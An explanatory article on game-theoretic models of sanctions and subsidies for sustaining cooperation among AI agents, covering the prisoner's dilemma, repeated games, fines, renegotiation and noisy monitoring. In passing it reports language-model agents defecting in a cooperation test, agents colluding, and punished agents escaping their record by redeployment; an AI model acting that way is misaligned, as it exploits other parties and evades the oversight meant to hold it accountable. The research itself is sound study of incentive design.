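# Sanctions and subsidies for sustaining cooperation among AI agents: game-theoretic models and evidence

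## What counts as a sanction or a subsidy, and in what kind of game?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant has a reason to act selfishly, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Fishing boats that share a stock of fish face a social dilemma, as do countries that share the atmosphere. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have analysed such situations since about 1950. Two remedies that recur in their work are sanctions and subsidies. A sanction is a loss that somebody imposes on a player because of what it did, such as a fine, exclusion, or the other players' refusal to go on cooperating. A subsidy is a payment, or a promise of payment, to a player for cooperating.

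AI agents can face social dilemmas too. An agent here is a program that acts to achieve a goal, usually its owner's, and agents with different owners may trade, bargain or share computing resources with no common authority over them. Most of the theory about penalties and payments among them comes from older work on people, animals and firms, and it relies on a few very small games.

### Three games

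The most famous social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how language models behave in social dilemmas, uses these payoffs.

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 3 points and cooperating brings 2. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better by one point either way, and game theorists call an action that is better whatever the others do *dominant*. To see that defecting is better, each player only has to know its own payoffs, and need not know whether the other player is rational (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 1997). So both defect and get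 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

The donation game shows more clearly why players are tempted to defect. A cooperator gives up c points so that the other player gains b points, where b is larger than c, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators get b − c each, two defectors get 0, a lone defector gets b and a lone cooperator gets −c. Whatever the other player does, defecting gets a player c more points than cooperating. Setting b = 2 and c = 1 and adding one point to every payoff gives the prisoner's dilemma above.

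The public goods game extends this to groups. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form. Each of n players either puts c into a common pot or keeps it. The pot then grows by a factor r, between 1 and n, and the whole group splits it equally. If k of the other players contribute, a contributor gets (k + 1)rc/n − c and a defector gets krc/n. A contribution returns only rc/n to the player who made it, so defecting gains that player c(1 − r/n). With three players, c = 1 and r = 1.5, the gain from defecting is 0.5. With thirty players and the same c and r, it is 0.95, because a contributor gets back only 0.05 of the 1 it puts in.

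Not every social dilemma has a dominant action. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, separate two reasons to defect: greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear, the loss avoided by not cooperating with a defector. Both equal 1 in the prisoner's dilemma used here. The stag hunt has fear but no greed, so a player who is sure its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. This difference matters a good deal for how long sanctions or subsidies have to continue.

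### The same choice, a different bill

Write θ for the size of an incentive: the number of points by which a sanction lowers, or a subsidy raises, the payoff of the player who receives it. Defecting is worth one extra point, so any θ above 1 should be enough to turn the choice round. With θ = 1.5, one player's payoffs look like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive: cooperate / defect | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
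| Fine of 1.5 for defecting: cooperate / defect | 2 / 1.5 | 0 / −0.5 |
| Payment of 1.5 for cooperating: cooperate / defect | 3.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 1 |

Cooperating earns half a point more than defecting in both columns, whether the game uses the fine or the payment. A player that only compares its options therefore has no reason to behave differently under the two schemes. At θ = 1, it would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

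Whether a subsidy or a sanction requires more spending depends on how many players cooperate. Suppose an institution gives each cooperator 1.5 points or takes 1.5 points from each defector, and spends one point for every point it adds or removes. If 90 of 100 players cooperate, rewarding them takes 135 points, while punishing the ten defectors takes 15. If only ten cooperate, rewarding them takes 15 points and punishing the defectors takes 135. Baumann and colleagues built a planner, a program that learned how to reward and punish two learning agents. It rewarded cooperation at first, when cooperation was rare. Once the agents cooperated most of the time, it stopped rewarding them and relied on punishing defection, and the sums it handed out shrank towards zero.

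In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who can influence players only by promising payments. They prove that the minimum cost of bringing about a chosen outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is 1 + 1 = 2. Mutual cooperation produces 4 points in total and mutual defection produces 2, so the subsidy equals the entire gain from cooperating. By contrast, a fine that deters all defection is never collected, so its only cost is monitoring the players.

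A subsidy can also be free. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe two agents choosing between a fast and a slow service, each of which slows down if both agents pick it. The outsider promises the first agent 10 points if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 points if both choose the slow one. The first agent should then choose fast whatever the second does, the second should choose slow, and the outsider never has to pay. This works because that division of the services was already an equilibrium, so the outsider only had to steer the agents to it. It would also work in a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so the outsider would have to pay to sustain it.

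An incentive that is inexpensive for the provider isn't necessarily worthwhile. Nguyen and colleagues argue for judging incentives by social welfare, the total payoff of all players minus what the provider spends on the incentives. A subsidy that transfers points one for one doesn't change this total, since the players gain what the provider loses. A fine paid in money is also only a transfer, but other sanctions can lower the total. For example, an agent locked out of a market loses something that nobody else receives.

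The line between a sanction and a subsidy is slightly blurry. Suppose each player hands over a deposit of 1.5 points before the game and gets it back only if it cooperates. One could call the refund a payment for cooperating or the forfeit a fine for defecting, and the payoff gap is the same either way. The useful test is whether the scheme leaves anyone with fewer points when everyone cooperates. The deposit doesn't, because every player gets it back, so it counts as a sanction.

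### Who applies the incentive

The other players can punish a defector themselves, most simply by refusing to cooperate with it. This is only possible in a *repeated game*, where the same players meet again and remember what happened. How much the future loss matters to the defector depends on the *discount factor* δ, the weight that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. One point per round forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 5 points when δ is 0.8. δ can also stand for the probability that there is a next round. John Nash noticed that the two readings are equivalent when he commented on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in 1950. A threat to withdraw cooperation also has to be credible.

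Players can also use *peer incentives*, spending their own points to change someone else's payoff. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models "social punishers", who cooperate and then spend points to reduce a defector's payoff, and "social rewarders", who cooperate and spend points to raise a cooperator's. A punisher who meets a defector therefore ends up worse off than a cooperator who does not punish. As the paper notes, punishment also lowers both players' payoffs, and no one receives the points they lose.

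An *institutional incentive* comes from a body outside the game. This is convenient for the modeller because the institution does not compete with anyone, so it always acts and the population cannot drive it out. Real institutions need funding. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), the players provide it by paying a fixed amount in advance, whereas peer punishers pay only when there is a defector to punish. Prepayment shows at once who has not paid for enforcement, though it looks wasteful in a population of cooperators.

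The players can instead bind themselves with a contract, which Tewolde and colleagues define as a change to the payoffs that sums to zero, so that whatever one player pays another receives. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma accept that anyone who defects owes the other 1.5 points. A lone defector then keeps 1.5 of its 3 points and the cooperator gets 1.5. If both defect, the debts cancel. Cooperating now brings 2 points against 1.5 for defecting when the other player cooperates, and 1.5 against 1 when the other defects. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy, and no outsider has spent anything. The same transfer is a sanction on one player and compensation for the other. However, both players must first agree to the contract, and something must make the defector pay.

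For AI agents, the loss need not be money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists penalties on the score that a learning agent tries to maximise, limits on its capabilities (such as cutting off a communication channel or access to a tool), and exclusion, ranging from a probationary pool to a permanent ban.

### Who is playing

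The one-point gap affects different kinds of players differently. *Rational players* know their payoffs and pick the best option. They respond to an incentive as soon as someone announces it, if they believe the announcement, so a fine can deter them for years without anyone paying it.

*Imitators* copy whoever is doing well, without any such calculation. The usual model of a large population of them is the *replicator dynamics*, equations in which a strategy that earns more than average becomes more common. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let players meet at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 1 + 2x. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate x(1 − x) × (−1), which is negative while both strategies are present, so cooperation dies out. An incentive of size θ changes the last factor to θ − 1, and cooperation spreads if θ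 is above 1, the same threshold as before. But if x is 0, the rate is 0 however large the subsidy, because there are no cooperators to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) stresses that "evolution" in these models can also mean a change in beliefs or habits. Tewolde and colleagues use the equations to ask what would happen if users kept switching to whichever language model earned the most points.

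In a small population of imitators, a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has, because it cannot meet itself. The earlier paper by Nguyen and colleagues gives the resulting payoff gap in the donation game as c + b/(N − 1) for N players. With 11 players and the numbers used here, the gap is 1.2, so a fine of 1.1 would not close it. Copying is also random in their model. One player adopts another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's lead in payoff and β is the *selection intensity*, which sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of copying when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 10. Incentives here change the probability of copying, so it makes little sense to ask for the exact size at which they start to work.

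*Reinforcement learners* are programs that repeat actions which have brought them reward. They need not see anyone else's payoff. Wolfram Barfuss, in a contribution to *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), recalls a result by Börgers and Sarin that one of the most basic learning rules can converge to the replicator dynamics, so findings about imitators often carry over to reinforcement learners. But a simple learner has no access to announcements and discovers a fine only by defecting and losing points, so the fine must be imposed before it can deter. The planner of Baumann and colleagues takes this into account by estimating how each payment will alter the learners' next update. This method assumes that the planner can observe the learners' internal workings, or can at least model them from their actions.

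*Language-model agents*, whose decisions come from a large language model, can read the rules, so they could in principle react to a sanction that has never been applied. It is less clear how much they value points. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total, and recent models given this instruction nearly always defect in a single round. *Institutional AI* (2026) recommends treating such agents as black boxes that adapt to incentives, without relying on any norms they may hold internally. This is a sensible precaution for a designer, but its accuracy as a description of the agents needs testing. Unlike a human offender, a punished agent can also be redeployed by its developer with slight changes, as Idowu and colleagues point out, and its bad record may not follow it.

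*AI developers* are the remaining kind of player. For them, cooperating might mean accepting the delay that safety work causes, and defecting might mean skipping that work. They are few, so equations for very large populations fit them poorly, and they cannot be sure of their rivals' payoffs. But they are subject to ordinary law. Idowu and colleagues cite the 2.93 billion euro fine that the European Commission imposed on a cartel of truck manufacturers in 2016.

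### What the designer leaves alone

All of this is narrower than *mechanism design*, the branch of economics in which a designer sets all the rules of a game, including what each player can do, what they learn, and what they receive at the end. An auctioneer worried about bidders rigging prices can fine those who are caught, which changes their payoffs. The auctioneer can also change the game itself by switching from open to sealed bids, so that a cartel member can undercut the others without their seeing it in time to retaliate.

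Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider has far less power than the auctioneer. It cannot forbid or enforce actions or make anyone pay. It can only make promises that the players believe, and it must be able to observe what they did. It needs to assume little about the players. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to transport, assumes only that agents trust the payments and avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Imposing sanctions requires more power than the outsider has, because someone must be able to take points from players against their will.

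Players can still defect under a sanction or subsidy. If the incentive is removed from a prisoner's dilemma, each player again gains one point by defecting, but two players who already cooperate in a stag hunt can continue without it. When Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner after a set number of rounds, the learners kept cooperating in some games, while in others cooperation needed continued intervention.

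## When is the threat of future punishment enough to sustain cooperation?

Two players who expect to meet again can sanction each other by refusing to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a defector gains one point immediately and loses one point in each later round of mutual defection. Whether these losses outweigh the gain depends on how long the retaliation lasts and on the discount factor δ.

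### How long the punishment has to last

A *trigger strategy* cooperates until it sees a defection and then punishes. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, both players defect forever afterwards. A player who keeps cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, derives this threshold for the same payoffs. If δ is the chance that there is another round, 1/2 means that the players expect only two rounds in total, so the condition is not very demanding. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

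Shorter punishments sustain cooperation only if players are more patient. If both players defect for two rounds as punishment and then go back to cooperating, the defector loses one point in each of those rounds, a loss worth δ + δ² today. This must be at least the one point gained by defecting, so δ must be at least about 0.62. With three rounds of punishment, the threshold is about 0.54. A single round is never enough, because a point lost tomorrow is worth less than a point gained today.

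The players must also be willing to carry out the threat. This holds in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point, including after someone has defected. The punishments above meet this condition because a player whose partner is about to defect can do no better than to defect too, and cooperating would not end the punishment any sooner.

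Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, usually fails. Suppose δ is 0.8 and one player defects once. If the victim retaliates, the two then take turns defecting, and the victim earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 8.3 points. If the victim cooperates instead, both players return to cooperation and the victim earns 10. A rational opponent would therefore know that a rational victim would not retaliate.

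Cooperation is harder to sustain when players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation is still possible in two cases. First, if the one-round game has several equilibria, players can agree to finish with a better one only if both have cooperated. In Ray's two-round example, each player gets 4 points in the second round if both cooperated in the first, and 1 point otherwise. The prospect of losing 3 points deters a player from defecting to gain 1 point when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Second, players may be unsure what kind of opponent they face. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that even a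 small chance of facing a player who carries out threats at their own expense can sustain cooperation through most of a long but finite game. These results describe rational players, and Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models respond to repetition in the same way.

### The folk theorems

The grim trigger is one case of a much more general result. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems* because the original one circulated in the 1950s before anyone published it. In that version, patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could impose. But it required only a Nash equilibrium, so it allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out.

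James Friedman's 1971 theorem fixed this for a smaller set of outcomes. It assumes that the players observe each other's actions, are patient enough, and are aiming for an outcome that gives everyone more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. If anyone deviates, they all play that equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because no player can gain by departing alone from a Nash equilibrium.

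Fudenberg and Maskin wanted to use harsher threats. Their benchmark is the *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, the payoff from mutual defection, so harsher threats add nothing. In other games the players can push a deviator well below its equilibrium payoff, but this may also hurt the punishers.

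Players may be unwilling to punish even if refusing to punish is itself punished, refusing to carry out that second punishment is punished too, and so on. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the punisher loses 2 points a round while the deviator gets 0. The punishment for refusing to punish therefore has to last longer than the original punishment, and the next one has to last longer still. Rounds in the distant future count for very little, so for any δ below 1, eventually no punishment is long enough.

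With two players, one way to punish defection is for both to minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds, meaning that each chooses the action that most limits the other's best possible payoff. If either departs from this, the count starts again. Each player therefore carries out the punishment because that is the quickest way back to cooperation.

This doesn't extend to larger groups, where it may be impossible to keep everyone's payoff low at once. For those groups, Fudenberg and Maskin have the players punish the deviator for a while and then give each punisher a small bonus in every later round. A punisher who shirks loses the bonus and becomes the next target. For this to work, there must be outcomes that benefit the punishers without also benefiting the deviator. The technical condition, *full dimensionality*, requires the set of possible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there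 are players.

They also show that punishment can be limited when players can't reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator. In their example, three players each choose one of two options, and all three get 1 point if they all choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. But everyone always gets the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers separately. Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives the players at least 1/4 point on average, however patient they are.

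The folk theorems allow too many equilibria. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, at every δ. Repetition can even make players worse off than playing once would. Ray describes a game whose only one-round equilibrium gives each player 4 points. If the game repeats and δ is at least about 0.71, the players can get stuck at 2 points each, because anyone who tries to do better sets off two rounds in which both get 0. Firms that keep prices high without discussing them rely on the same logic. So a proof that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium gives a fairly weak prediction, because something else has to steer the players to that equilibrium rather than to a worse one.

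### The stick and the carrot

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that one punishment for each player is enough, although a strategy could specify a different one for every history of play. That punishment is the worst credible future for the player, and it follows any deviation by that player, large or small. If it does not deter a deviation, no other credible punishment will. Abreu calls the collection of these worst futures an *optimal penal code*. If a player deviates from its own punishment, the punishment starts again.

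Abreu's example is a market with two firms, each of which chooses low, medium or high output. One firm's payoffs are:

| | Other firm low | Other firm medium | Other firm high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium | 15 | 7 | −4 |
| High | 7 | 5 | −15 |

The firms would like to keep output low and earn 10 each, but either could earn 15 by switching to medium while the other stays low. The only one-round equilibrium is for both to choose medium and earn 7 each. Ray calculates that the threat of returning to medium output forever sustains low output if δ is at least 5/8.

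The stick-and-carrot punishment is much shorter:

1. After any deviation, both firms produce high output for one round and get −15 each. This is the stick.
2. If both go through with it, they return to low output and 10 points a round. This is the carrot.
3. If either firm avoids the stick, the next round is another stick round.

A firm that avoids the stick does best by producing low output, which earns it 0 instead of −15 in that round. But it still faces the stick afterwards, before it can get the carrot. Accepting the punishment is worth −15 + 10δ/(1 − δ) in total, so delaying it is worthwhile only if that total is negative, which is true only when δ is below 3/5. At δ = 0.61, the threat of one terrible round therefore deters a firm that the threat of mediocre rounds forever would not.

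Punishments that treat the deviator differently from the other firm can sustain cooperation at an even lower δ. In one of Ray's versions, the deviator produces low output forever and earns 0 points, while the other firm produces high output and earns 7. The deviator can't earn more by changing its output. The punisher could earn 15 once by switching to medium output, but it would then be punished itself and earn 0 from then on. This works when δ is at least 8/15, or about 0.53.

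In the prisoner's dilemma, no punishment can lower the threshold below 1/2, because mutual defection already holds each player to its minmax. The stick-and-carrot approach can still shorten the punishment. For example, a defector may have to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and start again if it refuses. At δ = 0.8, the defector's discounted payoff from the start of the punishment is 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Refusing once would give it 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, so it accepts. Defecting in the first place yields 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, less than the 10 from cooperating. The same calculation for other values of δ shows that this one-round punishment gives a threshold of 1/2, as permanent mutual defection does.

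Abreu's result assumes that players move simultaneously within each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that it can fail when they move in turn. In one example, the first player can either cooperate or try to bribe the other two, offering x points to one and 10 − x to the other. The bribe fails only if both refuse, so the next round has to compensate them for what they turned down. If the compensation doesn't depend on x, each must expect at least 10 points, because each might have been offered the full 10, but the next round has only 10 points for them to share. The players can solve this by giving each of the two the amount they refused. In the other example, the deviator's and the punisher's payoffs rise and fall together. After one deviation, the next round has to give both players between 3 and 4 points so that the punisher is willing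 to act, and after another deviation it has to give them at most 2.

This matters for agents that negotiate by exchanging messages, since they respond to each other within a round. Using the same penalty for every violation may not be enough to make the other agents turn down a tempting offer.

### Fines that restore cooperation

Ending cooperation forever is a wasteful sanction. At δ = 0.8, each player loses 5 points, including the one who did nothing wrong. In *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2013) study players who can also pay each other at the start of every round. A player who defected in the last round owes the other a fine, and once it pays, both cooperate again. No court collects the fine, so the defector has to prefer paying it to refusing.

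The fine, F, must meet two conditions. First, it must deter defection. A defector gains 1 point now and pays F in the next round, so at δ = 0.8 we need 0.8F ≥ 1, or F of at least 1.25. Second, a defector must do at least as well by paying the fine as by refusing. A defector who pays gets 10 − F points from then on, and one who refuses gets 5 from permanent defection, so F can be at most 5. Any fine from 1.25 to 5 meets both conditions.

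For other values of δ, the fine has to lie between 1/δ and 1/(1 − δ). Both limits equal 2 at δ = 1/2, and no fine works below that value. The grim trigger has the same threshold, and Goldlücke and Kranz confirm that payments don't lower it in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Payments do reduce the players' combined loss after a defection. With a fine of 2, the defector's remaining total is 8 and the victim's is 12, for a combined 20 points, compared with 10 under permanent defection.

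Refusing to pay needn't end the relationship either. In Goldlücke and Kranz's scheme, it leads to one round of punishment and then another chance to pay, usually a smaller fine. Even if the players demand the same 2 points again, refusing is worth 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, which is less than the 8 from paying immediately.

Payments do help less patient players in other games. With payments, the threshold for keeping output low in Abreu's market example falls to 1/3. *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* (Kranz, 2012) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which one player gets 4 points from mutual cooperation and the other gets only 2. The first will cooperate if δ is at least 0.2, but the second only if δ is at least 0.8. If the first player regularly pays the second the equivalent of 1.5 points per round, both thresholds become 0.5. This payment is a subsidy for cooperating, and it works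 by moving some of the surplus to the player who is more tempted to defect.

Real groups appear to use such fines. Kranz reports that the citric acid and lysine cartels made members who exceeded their sales quota buy from competitors in the next period. The cartels could not realistically have asked a court to enforce this.

### Renegotiation

After a defection, players using the grim trigger get 5 points each if they carry out the threat and 10 each if they return to cooperating. If they can talk, they have a strong reason to agree to cooperate again, and a player who expects this will not take the threat seriously. Subgame perfection does not rule out such threats because it only requires that no player could gain by deviating alone.

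Goldlücke and Kranz use a test that Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed in 1989. An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads to a situation that both players would like to swap for another under the same agreement. The grim trigger fails this test. Fines do better because the victim profits from them. With a fine of 2, the victim expects 12 points once the defector pays, so it has no reason to accept 10 instead.

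The harder case is a defector who refuses to pay. Both players are then supposed to defect for a round, and both lose from that. If the defector can afterwards pay a fine of only 0.5 points, the victim's total from punishing is 1 + 0.8 × 10.5 = 9.4, so it would rather skip the punishment and take 10. If the later fine is 2, the victim's total from punishing is 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.6, so it will punish. A fine therefore has to be large enough both to deter defection and to compensate the victim for enforcing it. The round in which the defector cooperates and the victim defects also compensates the victim, who gets 3 + 8 = 11 points without any money changing hands.

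Stricter tests let the players switch to a completely different agreement. Goldlücke and Kranz find that there may be no agreement that passes these tests at intermediate values of δ. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) proves that one exists when the players are patient and have enough money to pay each other. But these tests assume that players will agree on any change that benefits both. Miller and Watson model the negotiation itself and find that the cooperation players can agree on depends on how they would behave if the talks broke down.

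### Mistakes and poor monitoring

So far, the players have seen each other's actions perfectly. Suppose instead that in each round in which both cooperate, there is a 5% chance that one of them wrongly sees a defection and sets off permanent punishment. Call the value of cooperating V. At δ = 0.8,

V = 2 + 0.8 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 5),

so V is about 9.2 instead of 10. Cooperating is still better than defecting, which is worth 7. For the choice between the two, the error works like a lower discount factor: the condition becomes 0.95δ ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least 0.53. The loss looks small mainly because a player with δ = 0.8 doesn't care much about the distant future. Cooperation has a less than even chance of surviving 14 rounds, and it never comes back.

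A two-round punishment wastes less. With the same error rate, cooperating is worth about 9.7 and defecting about 9.4, so a slightly less patient player would defect. Fines avoid most of this trade-off. If both players are equally likely to be fined by mistake, the fines they wrongly pay each other cancel out on average. The minimum fine rises from 1.25 to at most about 1.28, because each cooperator wrongly pays it in 2.5% of rounds.

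These figures assume that players always notice a real defection. Cooperation is much harder to sustain if the evidence is ambiguous. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only a public signal, such as a market price. The signal is high 90% of the time if both cooperate, 80% if one defects, and 10% if both defect. The paper shows that the players can't reach the payoffs of full cooperation, however patient they are.

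In the running game, a lone defection raises the chance of a low signal from 10% to 20%. To offset the defector's one-point gain, the punishment after a low signal must take 10 points from each player. But low signals also appear 10% of the time when both cooperate, so the punishment takes an average of one point per round from each player, which is all that each gains from cooperating. Greater patience makes a 10-point punishment possible but doesn't reduce this average loss.

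Fines paid from one player to the other can't help here because the signal doesn't reveal who defected. A punishment would have to take money from both. Goldluecke and Kranz (2010), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, model this joint loss as burning money, which could mean giving it to a charity. Designers of AI agents may therefore gain more from finding out which agent caused a failure than from detecting failures slightly more often.

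Cavounidis and colleagues are mainly interested in a different weakness of the theory, which is that many of its equilibria only work if everyone knows δ exactly. They look for *Blackwell equilibria*, whose strategies remain optimal for all sufficiently high values of δ at once. The requirement seems reasonable, since players rarely know precisely how long a relationship will last. How much it rules out depends on what the players can see:

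- If they see every action, very little changes. The grim trigger qualifies, as it works for every δ from 1/2 upwards, and a slightly modified folk theorem holds.
- If they see only a noisy public signal, the requirement generally rules out randomising between actions, unless the players are in a one-round equilibrium or share a public random device. This is a real loss. In the example above, players could do slightly better by sometimes defecting on purpose, because a second defection then makes the signal far more revealing. But a player only randomises if it is exactly indifferent, and the future rewards that make it indifferent at one δ fail to do so at another.
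- If each player sees only its own private signal, and the signals are independent given what the players did, then permanent defection is all that survives in the prisoner's dilemma. A player can't tell from its own signal whether the other is about to punish or to forgive. The other player's choice between the two therefore can't affect how it is treated, so it must be indifferent, which again requires an exact δ.

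The last result depends on a strict requirement. Earlier economists constructed cooperative equilibria under private monitoring by letting players randomise, and these equilibria still exist if the players know δ. The result also wouldn't apply to agents that share a log of what happened. This suggests that cooperation based on private, noisy observations is fragile, and that a shared record removes much of the difficulty.

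### Enforcement among strangers

In a large population, a defector may never meet its victim again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. In the model, as set out in *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023), players meet a random partner each round and don't learn who it is. Everyone cooperates until they encounter a defection, then defects against everybody. Defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it.

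This sanction spreads slowly because the number of infected players can at most double each round. In a community of 1,000, it takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, a loss ten rounds away counts for only about a tenth of its size, so members of the community have to be far more patient than a pair of players would.

Patience isn't enough, either. A player who has just met its first defector knows that very few others are defecting, and it could slow the spread by continuing to cooperate. It will start defecting only if cooperating with a defector would greatly reduce its payoff. Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. Because players who start defecting never stop, a single mistake also eventually destroys cooperation for everyone.

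Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 how to avoid both problems. All players see the same random number at the end of each round, and if it is high enough, they return to cooperating. These amnesties make the punishment milder. They are just frequent enough that a player who has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An infected player then prefers to defect, because an extra infection does less damage once others are already spreading defection. This works for any prisoner's dilemma and any community size if δ is close enough to 1. Ellison also showed that players can do without the random number. They can, for example, divide the rounds into ten separate games, playing each game every tenth round, so that a defection in one game has no effect on the other nine.

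Pei explains that this version can cope with occasional accidental defections but may fail when some players always defect. After an amnesty, someone who has met many defectors may conclude that defectors are common and see no point in cooperating again.

The method also relies on punishers gaining from punishment, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, where they punish by defecting. Pei contrasts this with buyers who decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer who has been cheated once still expects the next seller to be honest, so refusing to trust that seller would only hurt the buyer. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz showed in 2019 that large and patient communities can overcome this problem by delaying the punishment. Cheated buyers wait until so many others have seen cheating that refusing to buy is in their own interest. However, the scheme needs every player to follow a long timetable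 and draw complicated conclusions about what strangers have seen.

A second, more practical result in Kandori's paper is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community updates by a fixed rule. Strangers can tell from the label alone whether to cooperate, so they punish a defector at its next meeting and don't punish anyone else. Among AI agents, this only works if an agent keeps its label when it is redeployed.

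## How large must an incentive be, and is it cheaper to reward or to punish?

In the first section, a fine of just over 1 point was enough to deter defection because the institution caught every defector. Real institutions miss some defectors and penalise some cooperators. Both kinds of error raise the penalty needed to deter defection, and wrongful penalties also lower cooperators' payoffs.

### Missed defections and false alarms

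Suppose an institution catches each defection with probability p and then imposes a penalty of size θ. Let g be the gain from defecting, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. A player that cares about its average payoff will cooperate if

pθ ≥ g.

The penalty must be at least 2 if the institution catches half of all defections, and at least 20 if it catches one in twenty.

Now suppose the institution also penalises cooperators by mistake, with probability q. A defector loses pθ on average and a cooperator loses qθ. Only the difference deters defection, so the condition becomes

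(p − q)θ ≥ g.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the penalty must be at least 2.5. At a penalty of 2.5, a player that always cooperates loses an average of 0.25 points a round.

At the smallest penalty that works, this loss equals g/(p/q − 1), so for a given g it depends only on how many times likelier a defector is than a cooperator to suffer the penalty. If a defector is five times as likely, cooperators lose 0.25 points a round. If it is only twice as likely, they lose a full point, all they gain from cooperating. The noisy market price in the previous section had the same problem.

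Inspecting twice as often doubles both the chance of punishing a defector (p) and the chance of punishing a cooperator (q). The institution can then halve the penalty, but cooperators incur it twice as often, so their average loss stays the same. Requiring two independent pieces of evidence reduces that loss. In the example, p falls to 0.25 and q to 0.01, so the penalty has to rise to about 4.2, but the average loss to a cooperator falls to about 0.04. An institution can also start with small penalties and raise them for repeat offenders.

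The same errors make subsidies expensive. Suppose the institution pays θ to every player it doesn't suspect. With the original error rates, a cooperator receives the payment 90% of the time and a defector 50% of the time, so the payment must again be at least 2.5. At that minimum, the institution spends an average of 2.25 points per cooperator per round. A fine of the same size would instead collect an average of 0.25 points per cooperator per round, which the institution could return to the players in equal shares, but it can't return what a player loses from a suspension.

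Penalties are often limited in size. The institution can't take more than the deposit, so the 1.5-point deposit described in the first section deters defection only if p − q is at least 2/3. Large but rare penalties may also work badly on reinforcement learners. If the institution catches one defection in twenty, a learner will typically profit from defecting many times before it is first penalized.

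### How much imitators need

In a finite population of imitators, chance affects who copies whom, so no incentive can guarantee cooperation. In *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, Duong and Han (2021) determine how large an incentive must be for the population to cooperate most of the time in the donation game and the public goods game.

In a donation game with N players, a cooperator earns g = c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector, however many players cooperate. With an incentive of size θ, it leads by θ − g instead, or trails if θ is too small. The derivation has three steps:

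1. The number of cooperators can change only when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs. Under the copying rule from the first section, a rise by one is e^(β(θ − g)) times as likely as a fall by one, where β is the selection intensity. This ratio is the same for every mix of players.
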